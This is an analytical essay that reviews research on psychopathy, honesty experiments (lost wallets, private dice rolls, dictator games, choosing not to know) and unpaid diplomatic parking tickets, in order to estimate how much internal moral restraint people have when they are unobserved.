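Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, gave psychopathy its modern description in the 1940s. According to Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, he defined it by personality rather than by crime. He described people who were charming and intelligent and had no delusions, but who felt no remorse or shame, seemed unable to love, and were rarely nervous. Cleckley thought many criminals weren't psychopaths and some psychopaths would never commit a crime. He also thought psychopaths failed to follow any plan in life, so his description does not fit well with an agent that chooses every action for its results.

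Most research on offenders now uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A clinician interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. The items form two main groups. The emotional items (Factor 1) include shallow feelings, glib charm and a lack of remorse. The lifestyle items (Factor 2) include impulsiveness, early behavior problems and living off other people.

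These two groups affect different parts of the sum G − qS − δL − m. High scores on the emotional items suggest a low m, the internal penalty for a wrongful act. High scores on the lifestyle items have more to do with a low δ, the weight a person gives to the future, and with acting before thinking. A single total combines weak social feeling with recklessness, which leads to crime in a different way. Hare also developed the checklist with prisoners, and three of its items are scored directly on past offenses.

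Psychiatrists have a separate diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder, which they make mainly from conduct. They look for a long record of lawbreaking, deceit, aggression or recklessness that began with serious behavior problems before age 15. A lack of remorse is one possible sign but isn't required, so a man who gets into fights every month and feels terrible afterwards could qualify. A cold, careful swindler would not qualify if he had no serious behavior problems as a child.

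### How common psychopathy is

Byrnes's guess that roughly 1% of people are fairly sociopathic agrees with the strictest measurements, but other measurements give several times that rate. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples from 15 studies, covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

| Samples | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
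|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community residents | 1.9% | 0 to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Staff of particular organizations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |

The estimate seems to vary more than fourfold with the instrument used, but the instruments were given to different kinds of people. When Sanz-García and colleagues put both factors into one analysis, the type of sample still mattered, and the effect of the instrument narrowly missed statistical significance. The high figure for organizations comes from only three studies, with 668 people in total.

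Some of the questionnaire figures also depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. Three of the studies counted people as psychopathic if they scored above 70 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference population will score above 70, however kind or callous that population is. A fourth study used a cutoff of 65, which would include about 6.7%. Researchers can use a questionnaire like this to show that one group is more callous than another, but not to find out how many people have no conscience.

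There may be no natural line between psychopathy and normal personality. Most of the evidence that Sanz-García and colleagues review treats psychopathy as an extreme of normal personality rather than a separate category. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) gave 682 adults a general personality questionnaire, applied six definitions of psychopathy to the answers, and found low rates under all six. If psychopathy is a matter of degree, m presumably is too, and many people may have a fairly low m without qualifying for a diagnosis.

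### Crime and reoffending

Psychopathy is far more common in prisons than in the general population. In the North American samples that Hare used as a reference for the checklist, 15.7% of male prisoners and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more. In a meta-analysis, Fox and DeLisi found a rate of 27.8% among people who had committed homicide, about 23 times the 1.2% rate in the general population.

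The ratio is rough, because the 1.2% could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 3.7%. It also exaggerates the effect of missing feelings, since the checklist gives points for a criminal record. The same problem affects Hare's claim that the checklist helps predict who will be violent or reoffend. Past crime predicts future crime whatever the offender feels, so a successful prediction doesn't show that callousness caused the crime.

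*The anatomy of empathy* attributes a disproportionate amount of violent crime to psychopathic people. It also describes similar traits in some children with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent antisocial behavior in the young. Researchers call these traits "callous-unemotional". If psychopathy were inborn, we would expect to see signs of it in childhood, but early experience could also cause them.

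### Knowing right from wrong

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) tested whether some people behave badly because they don't know the rules. The participants were 14 psychopathic men and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric center, and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas and said whether he would do what the dilemma proposed. Seven involved harm at a distance, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved physical contact, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

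All three groups accepted harm at a distance more readily than harm by contact, and their answers didn't differ significantly on either kind. The groups also didn't differ on a questionnaire about the importance of things like keeping promises and not stealing. But in a standard stress test, the psychopathic men showed no significant rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, while the other two groups did.

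The finding that psychopathic men know right from wrong rests on a small sample. Comparing 14 men with 35 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. On 8 of the 11 contact dilemmas where the harm would help other people, the psychopathic men said yes more often than the comparison groups, by 20 to 40 percentage points on four of them. Only three dilemmas asked about harming someone for one's own benefit, the choice most relevant to ruthlessness. Men in a forensic hospital also have good reason to give respectable answers.

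Cima and colleagues didn't measure whether the men cared. They inferred that they didn't from their crimes and their flat emotional responses.

Other evidence also mostly points to small differences in moral judgment. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a weak link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. Some researchers separate judging an act from choosing it, and *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a difference only in choice. That distinction doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because the Dutch dilemmas asked what the men would do and still showed no difference.

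*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment with American online workers, designed to separate knowledge of society's rules from personal standards. Some participants said whether they themselves found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's understanding of the rules, the traits should be linked to the answers to both questions in the same way. The results suggested that the traits are linked to differences in both understanding and personal standards.

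Psychopathic people probably know the ordinary rules well enough, perhaps with subtle gaps, so a person can know a norm without internalizing it. People with more psychopathic traits also tend to see morality as a smaller part of who they are, however they judge moral dilemmas. That would make sense if they get little Approval Reward from imagining themselves as good people.

### Weak feelings or narrow attention

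In a 2013 experiment, Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 comparison subjects while they watched short films of hands touching or hurting each other. The researchers also touched the subjects' own hands in similar ways to see which brain regions became active. When the offenders simply watched the films, those regions responded less than they did in the comparison group. The difference was much smaller when the researchers asked them to feel with the people in the films.

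Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can empathize deliberately but show less spontaneous empathy than other people. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this kind of interpretation "somewhat speculative", because the evidence is purely neural. A brain region that is active when someone is hurt may also be active for other reasons, so the scans don't prove that the offenders felt anything. Their deliberate empathy may not be fully normal, since people with more psychopathic traits were less accurate at working out what someone else would feel in a different imaging task.

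The experiment does help explain earlier results. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most researchers had shown psychopathic people upsetting pictures or sounds and recorded their reactions without asking them to do anything. Such experiments can show that psychopathic people don't respond, but not that they are unable to. Spontaneous reactions are still the important ones for restraint, because someone about to attack a person usually has no one asking him to imagine the victim's feelings.

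The psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues proposed that psychopathy stems from a problem with attention rather than from weak empathy. According to their response modulation hypothesis, once psychopathic people are pursuing a goal, they have trouble shifting their attention to anything else. They would therefore overlook both a victim's distress and signs that they were about to be caught.

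The accounts make different predictions about punishment. Suppose a clerk could steal 100, the expected punishment is 50, the discounted loss of cooperation is 20, and an ordinary clerk's aversion to stealing is 60. A callous clerk has no such aversion but weighs everything else correctly. An inattentive clerk would feel the full aversion if he thought about it, but once he sees the money he thinks of nothing else.

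| | Ordinary clerk | Callous clerk | Inattentive clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment is 50 | −30 | +30 | +100 |
| Expected punishment is 120 | −100 | −40 | +100 |

Heavier punishment stops the callous clerk but has no effect on the inattentive one. Only the callous clerk is a ruthless consequentialist. The inattentive clerk is a danger to himself as well as his employer, and reminding him of the victim at the right moment might stop him.

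Meffert's result favors the attention account, because an instruction to feel with someone also directs attention to them. But the instruction didn't remove the whole difference, and *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* mentions another possibility, that psychopathic people are less motivated to respond emotionally.

In Byrnes's theory, weak feeling and narrow attention would tend to occur together. Someone whose circuit responded weakly would get little reward from noticing how others feel, and might stop noticing. The scans can't show whether the weak feeling or the narrow attention came first.

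Claims that psychopathic people have unusually shaped brains need particular caution. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) compared original studies of brain structure in psychopathy with the review articles that summarize them. The reviews cited a significantly smaller proportion of null findings than the original studies had reported. This can happen easily because one scan measures many regions. If a team compares 20 regions and finds a difference in two, and a reviewer mentions only those two, readers will think there is a clear abnormality. Meffert's team measured activity rather than structure, so the criticism doesn't apply directly to their experiment, but measuring brain activity also gives researchers many chances to find a difference somewhere.

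### Early and late damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries allow a clearer comparison, because doctors know which part of the brain was lost and at what age. The relevant area is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (*Arrested development*, 2014) tested whether damage there has a different effect in childhood than in adulthood. According to *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* (Ulu, 2014), they compared eight people who had the damage by age 16 with six who had it as adults, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people.

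In *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (University of Iowa, 2014), the participants judged 50 imaginary situations. The people with early prefrontal damage were more likely than every other group to approve of breaking a moral rule for their own benefit. One said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. Those injured before age five approved most often, while people injured as adults rarely approved, much like healthy people. Only eight people had early damage, so the comparison by age depends on very few cases.

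The people with early damage weren't indifferent to others. They were as willing as anyone to approve of a lie that would save other people from harm. In the simple moral cases, their answers differed from other people's only when someone else's welfare conflicted with their own interests. In harder cases, such as smothering a crying baby to save a group, patients with ventromedial damage approved of the harm more often than the comparison groups.

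The team also reanalyzed answers from psychopathic criminals and found that they, too, endorsed self-serving acts more often than other criminals did. This weakens the conclusion that Cima and colleagues drew from their small sample, since only three of their dilemmas were about self-serving acts.

People's judgments about imaginary cases may differ from what they do. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described the lives of two people with very early brain injuries, neither of whom showed any guilt about their misconduct. A vehicle ran over one of them when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and other children, shoplifted, lied constantly and attacked people. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. Surgeons removed a tumor from the other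 patient's brain when he was three months old. He got through school, but afterwards he ran up large debts, committed clumsy petty thefts and sometimes assaulted people.

Both grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who turned out well, so poor parenting is an unlikely explanation. They had normal intelligence, but when the researchers asked them about moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might.

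The neurologists compared them with more than 25 patients whose prefrontal damage had occurred in adulthood.

| | Damage before 16 months | Damage in adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of social rules | Poor | Could still state the rules and solve social problems on paper |
| Planning | Chose quick gains that led to larger losses | Chose quick gains that led to larger losses |
| Conduct | Stole, lied and assaulted people | Impulsive, but generally didn't steal or attack people, and mostly harmed themselves |

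The planning result comes from a gambling game with several decks of cards. Some decks gave large wins but even larger losses over time, while others gave small wins but an overall profit. Healthy players learned to prefer the profitable decks. They also began to sweat slightly before choosing a risky card. Both groups of patients kept choosing the losing decks, and neither group showed this warning response.

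This is useful evidence about impulsiveness, the obvious alternative explanation for psychopathic crime. If poor planning were enough to make people steal and attack others, patients injured as adults should do so too, but they are usually harmless. This suggests that something they acquired before the injury still restrained them. We can't tell whether it was a feeling or a set of rules, because the two patients injured early in life lacked both.

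The injuries also raise doubts about whether inborn drives are enough. The prefrontal cortex belongs to what Byrnes calls the learning part of the brain, not the steering part. If he is right, the accident and the tumor may have left the patients' inborn reward circuits intact but damaged their ability to learn from them. The Iowa researchers suggest something similar. A child who grabs another child's toy angers the other child, and perhaps a parent, and normally comes to dislike the idea of grabbing. If an injury blocked this learning, V, the learned badness of grabbing in the earlier learning rule, would stay at zero however strongly the child's reward system reacted.

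Both patients were impulsively aggressive and made childlike attempts to hide what they had done. Neither was much like a ruthless consequentialist, or even a typical psychopath. Since 1947, doctors have described other patients with early prefrontal damage who had similar social problems, although the outcomes vary.

### Why most psychopathic people are not in prison

By a rough calculation, about seven in eight people with psychopathy are outside prison at any one time. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 adults are prisoners, a high rate by international standards. If 16% of the prisoners and 1.2% of the other 9,900 adults are psychopathic, there are 16 people with psychopathy in prison and about 119 outside.

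Some psychopaths have been in prison, and others commit crimes without being caught. But researchers also recognize "integrated" psychopaths, who are neither criminal nor violent, and "successful" ones, who do very well. Sanz-García and colleagues cite Dutton's online survey of 5,400 people in Britain, in which chief executives, lawyers, surgeons, priests and chefs were among those with the highest scores for psychopathic traits, while nurses, teachers and accountants scored low. The survey is weak evidence about who lacks a conscience, because the respondents rated themselves and some definitions of psychopathy include fearlessness and self-confidence, so a surgeon could score highly without being callous.

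Self-interest can explain why psychopathic people often obey the law, without any hidden kindness. Like the clerk in the first section, a callous person who plans well should behave much like everyone else where the law is effective and other people remember wrongs. The difference should appear in wrongs that carry little punishment. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists some of these as typical of psychopathy, including lying, taking advantage of people and abandoning relationships. Reckless people do these things too, so the list doesn't prove that the people who do them have calculated the risks.

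Prison research is likely to miss the people without social feelings who plan best. Suppose 100 people have no concern for others, and half of them plan well. If half of the poor planners end up in prison but only 5% of the good ones do, the prison will hold 25 poor planners and two or three good ones. A researcher who tested these prisoners would conclude that people without social feelings are nearly always impulsive, even though half of the original 100 plan well.

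To separate the two, researchers would need to find people who score high on the checklist's emotional items and low on its lifestyle items, and watch them make real choices that nobody could trace to them. The dilemma studies asked about imaginary acts, and Meffert's team recorded brain activity. This work therefore doesn't show how large m is in an ordinary person, or how much worse callous people with good judgment would behave if they were sure of getting away with it.

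## Lost wallets, private dice rolls and anonymous gifts

Economists measure restraint in ordinary people by offering them real money at someone else's expense, with almost no risk that anyone will find out. If q, S and L are near zero, G − qS − δL − m is roughly G − m. Anyone who passes up the money must then have an internal aversion to taking it, m, at least as large as the gain, G.

People may act honestly when nobody is watching because they care about the person who would lose, or because they want to think of themselves as honest. They may also still fear exposure, because they never quite believe that nobody will find out. When researchers change the situation, people should react differently depending on which of these motives they have.

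| Change | If people fear exposure | If they protect their self-image | If they care about the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find out, and people believe it | Restraint disappears | Restraint stays | Restraint stays |
| People can avoid learning what harm they do | Restraint weakens if the excuse would convince others | Restraint weakens | Restraint stays, because they want to know |
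| The other person gets a name or a face, but can't identify them | Little change | Little change | Restraint grows |

### Lost wallets

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant walked into a bank, museum, post office, hotel or police station and told an employee that he had found the wallet around the corner and was in a hurry. He asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and three business cards showing the owner's name and email address. Some wallets held no money and others held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers waited 100 days to see whether anyone wrote to the owner.

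Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly lower it in any country. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tried wallets with $94.15, and employees reported even more of those. Few people had expected this. The team asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results, and offered the public a bonus for accuracy.

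| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported (three countries together) | Public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Greed and concern for the owner aren't enough to explain this pattern. Suppose a receptionist puts the nuisance of writing the email at 5 and her distress at the thought of the owner without his key at 3. If the wallet holds no money, ignoring it leaves her ahead by 5 − 3 = 2, so she ignores it. If it holds 13 in cash, and she cares about the owner's money a fifth as much as her own, his loss counts for 2.6. Keeping the wallet is then worth 13 + 5 − 3 − 2.6 = 12.4, so she is more tempted than before. But if keeping cash would also make her feel like a thief, and that feeling takes away 1 for every 1 she keeps, the total falls by 13 to −0.6, and she writes the email.

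Cohn and colleagues propose a model of this kind, in which people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and dislike it more when more money is involved. To measure concern for the owner, they left the key out of some wallets, since a key is valuable to the owner but useless to the finder. When the key was there, the reporting rate was higher by 9.2 percentage points. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference. So both concern and self-image seem to matter, and self-image accounts for most of the effect of money.

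If this is right, m can grow with G, at least for sums up to about $94, so a larger gain won't necessarily outweigh it. If an employee reports a wallet with that much in it and really has nothing to fear from keeping it, their m must be above $94. Of the employees who received such a wallet, 72% reported it. Nobody has run an experiment of this size with $50,000 in each wallet, so we don't know how large G would have to be to exceed m.

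Cohn told UZH News, the University of Zurich's news site, that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a short-term gain. This is too strong as a claim about everyone, because employees sent no email about more than a quarter of the $94 wallets. But failing to write doesn't prove that an employee stole the money. Most employees who received a wallet without money didn't write either, although they had nothing to gain by keeping it. Many were probably busy, forgetful or unwilling to make the effort.

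Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that the employees may have been more honest than if they had found the wallet themselves. The assistant who handed it over appeared to have already decided not to keep it, and people tend to copy those around them. This could have raised all the rates, but it doesn't explain why they were higher when the wallet held more money.

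### What an unanswered email means

China had the lowest reporting rate of the 40 countries, and many people there thought the test was unfair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated it in China and also went back to ask for the wallets. Only 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets, according to *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Most of the employees who didn't email had kept the wallet safe.

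Email also seems to have been the wrong contact method for China. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs...* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese participants were much more likely to label their belongings with a contact on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, than with an email address. The team handed in 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a WeChat code and no money, and finders reported 59.3% of them. In Cohn's study, Chinese employees had reported 7% of the wallets without money. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because they changed more than the contact method, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that everyone who sent no email stole the wallet.

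Recovery has the opposite fault. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024) pointed out that people anywhere are more likely to hand over a wallet when someone asks for it in person. An employee who wants to keep it then has to lie to someone's face, and may get caught. An unprompted email is therefore better evidence of conscience, although recovery is the better measure of where the wallets went.

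The Chinese data allow a rough estimate of actual theft. Three of the original researchers reanalyzed them in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*. About 22% of all the wallets were never recovered, and money was missing from about 10% of the recovered wallets that had held any. If employees stole every missing wallet, roughly 30% of those who received cash took something. If colleagues mislaid every missing wallet or gave it to the police, about 8% did. The true figure for these employees is probably in between, and far below the 73% who sent no email.

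Yang and colleagues also argued that people in more collectivist places express honesty through safekeeping, and reported that more collectivist provinces returned more wallets. The original researchers found an error in this analysis. It adjusted separately for every city and also included a collectivism score that was the same for everyone in a city, so the score added no information beyond the city adjustments. Changing the baseline city, which should make no difference, moved the estimated effect of collectivism from strongly positive to strongly negative. Without the city adjustments, the effect was small and no longer statistically significant.

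Some of the replicators answered that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.*). Gelman explained that this doesn't help, since everyone in a city is also in the same province.

The argument about collectivism does not undermine the most surprising result of Cohn's study, that people are more likely to email the owner of a lost wallet if it contains money. The researchers who set out to correct the study found the same effect. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a blog post by Heretical Insights that defends China's reputation, gives the replication's email rates as 22.2% for wallets without money and 32.7% for wallets with money.

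They may not have found the same cause. Hung and colleagues asked 1,052 people in China how they would react to finding different wallets, and many suspected a scam in which the "owner" would accuse the finder of stealing money from the wallet. They were more suspicious of a wallet without money than of one with a lot. Some people may therefore report wallets with a lot of money more often because they are less suspicious of them, not because keeping them would feel worse. But the wallets in the survey were imaginary, and people were also more afraid of being seen as a thief when the wallet had money in it.

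### Private dice rolls

A receptionist who keeps a lost wallet might still be found out by an employer or colleagues. In a private dice roll, a participant rolls a die where no one else can see it and reports the number, so nobody else can learn whether the report is true. In one version, the researcher pays the reported number in Swiss francs, except that a 6 pays nothing. Every participant can therefore claim 5 francs without being caught.

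The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied, but knows what honest reports from a large group would look like. If 600 people roll a fair die, about 100 should get each number. The table compares these expected counts with two invented sets of reports.

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 |
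| Many people lie a little | 50 | 70 | 85 | 105 | 130 | 160 | 3.125 |
| A quarter of people always claim 5 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 225 | 3.125 |

In the second row, 160 people claimed 5 francs, though only about 100 can have rolled a 5. Some of the 160 are lying, but nobody can tell which. About 100 people must also have rolled the number that pays nothing, and only 50 reported it. Assuming no one lies to earn less, those 50 told the truth when a lie would have earned them money.

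The average shows how much of the available money the group took by lying:

**share of the gain taken = (average claim − honest average) / (highest claim − honest average)**

For both groups of liars in the table, this is (3.125 − 2.5) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.25, so they took a quarter of what they could have gained by lying.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, whereas ruthless consequentialists would have given up nothing. The share hardly depended on the stakes, which ranged from a few cents to about 50 dollars.

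As the table shows, the same average can come from a few people telling big lies while the rest are honest, or from many people telling small lies, so the three-quarters figure is a share of the gain and not of the people. In real reports, people usually claim both the highest and second-highest amounts more often than chance would produce, so at least some of them lie for less than the maximum.

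Partial lying is odd for someone who only wants money, because claiming 4 is no safer than claiming 5. It makes sense for people who care what others will think, since a 5 looks more suspicious, or who want to feel fairly honest. Abeler and colleagues tested many theories against the data and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest resembles Byrnes's Approval Reward, and it can affect people even when nobody could punish them.

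Concern for a victim probably explains very little here, because the money comes only from a research budget. The dice results therefore suggest that people dislike lying itself, apart from any sympathy. This dislike also appears outside the laboratory. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reports in this kind of experiment correlated with how much they cheated elsewhere.

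### Anonymous gifts

In a dictator game, a researcher gives one person some money, perhaps $10, and lets them decide how much to give an anonymous stranger. The stranger has to accept the amount and can't reward or punish the giver. A person who cares only about money would give nothing.

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred such experiments. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money. Around 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. The average changes a great deal with small changes in the setting, although Engel's figures are often taken as a measure of how much people care about strangers.

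Some of those changes point to real concern for the recipient. When the economists Bohnet and Frey let dictators see who the recipient was and hear a little about them, the average gift rose to 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave more than half. The recipients couldn't identify the dictators, so the dictators weren't giving more out of fear of being confronted afterwards. Charness and Gneezy told dictators only the recipient's family name, and the average rose from 18% to 27%. Byrnes's theory would predict this, because the circuit he proposes is triggered only by the thought of a particular person.

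Other results suggest that people care about appearances. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List gave both people in each pair $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to share. In the ordinary version, 71% of dictators gave something. When other dictators could also take up to $1 of the stranger's money, only 35% gave anything. When they could take up to $5, only 10% gave anything.

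Adding the option to take money from the stranger changes how giving nothing looks. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the meanest choice available, but in List's version it is a decent compromise between giving and taking. Many of his dictators apparently wanted to avoid seeming like the worst kind of person the game allowed, whether to themselves or to the experimenter. If they had given because they preferred the stranger to have more, the new option should have made no difference, since someone who would rather give $1 than nothing could still give $1.

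Engel's meta-analysis found that the option to take money had no significant effect on giving. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a page in an online atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) checked the analysis and found it robust except on this point. They concluded that the option clearly reduces giving, as List had reported.

### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes an experiment that separates concern for others from self-image more clearly. Dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In the basic version, everyone knew that the other person got $1 under A and $5 under B. About three-quarters of the dictators gave up a dollar and chose B.

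In another version, the dictators didn't know what the other person would get. The other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed. If they were reversed, A was better for both people. A dictator could find out for free by clicking a button.

Someone willing to give up $1 to save a stranger $4 should always click to find out whether A would hurt the other person. If A is harmless, they can take the $6, and if it's harmful, they can choose B as before. Yet 44% of the dictators didn't click. When A did hurt the other person, nearly two-thirds chose it, compared with about a quarter in the basic version.

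These groups were small, but later research supports the result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this type, with more than 6,500 participants in total. Of these, 40% avoided the free information, and generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when researchers simply told people the consequences.

The people who looked away weren't indifferent, or they would have chosen A in the basic version too. They seem to have disliked knowingly taking $4 from someone to gain $1, but not to have minded much if it happened without their knowledge. Byrnes also thinks that people often avoid feeling sympathy by not thinking about the victim. In the sum, m depended on what the dictators knew, and they could lower it at no cost by remaining ignorant.

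This limits what we can infer from the wallets. The owner's name, key and shopping list were visible through the plastic, so the employee could hardly avoid knowing whose money it was. A manager who approves a cheaper supplier without asking why it is cheap can protect his self-image much more easily. If we estimate m from experiments in which the harm is obvious, we will therefore tend to overestimate it for situations where people can avoid seeing the harm.

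### Whether people ever feel unobserved

A skeptic could reply that all these people behaved well because they never quite believed that they were alone. They might have suspected a hidden camera or cared what the experimenter thought of them. Restraint that seems to come from m would then come from a mistaken estimate of q.

The skeptic is partly right about gifts. In the 1990s, Hoffman and colleagues ran dictator games in which even the experimenter couldn't learn who had given what, and giving fell by about half. *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (Winking and Mizer, 2013) reports a test on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man who said he was leaving town gave casino chips to someone waiting there, while a stranger stood nearby. None of the recipients shared the chips with the stranger, including those who were told they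 could. Other people, who knew they were in an experiment, shared about as much as participants do in laboratories.

Much of the generosity in dictator games therefore seems to come from knowing that a researcher has asked about sharing. But the people who kept the chips at the bus stop didn't wrong anyone, and a person can do that without being ruthless. Few of us think we owe half of an unexpected gift to whoever is standing nearby. A better test of ruthlessness is whether people take what belongs to someone else.

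The wallet study is such a test, and its participants didn't know they were in an experiment. Cohn and colleagues also checked whether fear of punishment explained the effect of money. If it did, money should have made more difference when security cameras or other people were present, or in American states with stricter lost-property laws. None of these factors meaningfully changed the effect.

This check tests only the difference that money made, not the overall level of honesty. Heretical Insights reports, from the replicators' reply, that several employees shared responsibility for the wallet in 81% of cases in the Chinese replication. Someone who expects a colleague to ask about the wallet isn't really unobserved, even without a camera, so part of the 51% may still reflect q and L.

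The presence of colleagues can't explain the dice results, and fear of a hidden camera doesn't explain them well. A participant who believes someone is secretly watching shouldn't lie at all, because a camera would expose a false 4 as easily as a false 5. People who lie partway must therefore think the roll is private. They worry about how their claim will look to someone who can't see the die, or to themselves. Fear of a camera could still explain why some people reported honestly.

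These experiments can't rule out that people might know they are alone and still act, out of habit, as if someone were watching. Most of the experiments observe each person only once or a few times, which is too few for a habit to disappear. In the earlier calculation of how unobserved cheating comes to seem harmless, a learned penalty of −10 was still −9 after the first safe occasion, even when nothing in the reward system supported it. A person whose penalty was fading in this way would report the same die roll as a person with a lasting conscience.

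By the time adults take part in an economist's experiment, however, they have had many chances to steal without being caught, such as when they were alone with other people's coats, unlocked bicycles or shared food. If people were honest in private only out of a habit formed while being watched, those who sometimes gave in to temptation should have lost most of that habit by then. To distinguish a fading habit from a lasting conscience, researchers would have to give the same people dozens of private chances to cheat and see whether those who start lying keep lying more, or level off well below the maximum.

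## Diplomats who could not be fined

For years, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could park illegally as often as they liked, and the city couldn't make them pay the fines. They came from most of the world's countries but worked in the same part of Manhattan. Differences in how they parked can therefore show how much restraint people bring from home when the city can't enforce the law.

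### Parking without penalties

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used New York City's parking records to separate the effect of norms from the effect of enforcement. Where people tolerate corruption, enforcement also tends to be weak, so it is hard to tell whether officials in an honest country behave well because of their norms or because of the police. In New York, diplomats from 149 countries faced the same lack of enforcement. Officers could ticket their cars, but diplomatic immunity protected the drivers from any penalty for ignoring the tickets.

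Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 parking tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. There were about 1,700 diplomats at the start of that period. Of the violations, 43% were for stopping in a no-standing or loading zone, which typically meant blocking a driveway or business entrance. Another 7% were for parking in front of a fire hydrant.

The missions differed enormously. In this selection, a higher corruption score means that experts and investors thought the country more corrupt.

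| Mission | Corruption score, 1998 | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | −2.21 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait's diplomats each averaged about one unpaid ticket per working day. Kuwait and Colombia both contradict the idea that diplomats' parking reflects how officials behave at home. The raw correlation between corruption and tickets is also weak, at about 0.18. The link is clearer in a statistical model that accounts for the size of each mission and suits counts with a few very large values. In that model, a country with Norway's corruption score has about 80% fewer unpaid tickets than one with Nigeria's.

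Fisman and Miguel still found the link after adjusting for national income, which could matter because rich countries might have rented more parking spaces. It also held for tickets that drivers got between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., more than five blocks from the UN, when they were probably not on official business.

In October 2002, the State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic license plates from any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets. The average mission had left about 196 tickets a year unpaid over the previous five years. Over the next three years, it left fewer than four a year unpaid, a fall of 98%.

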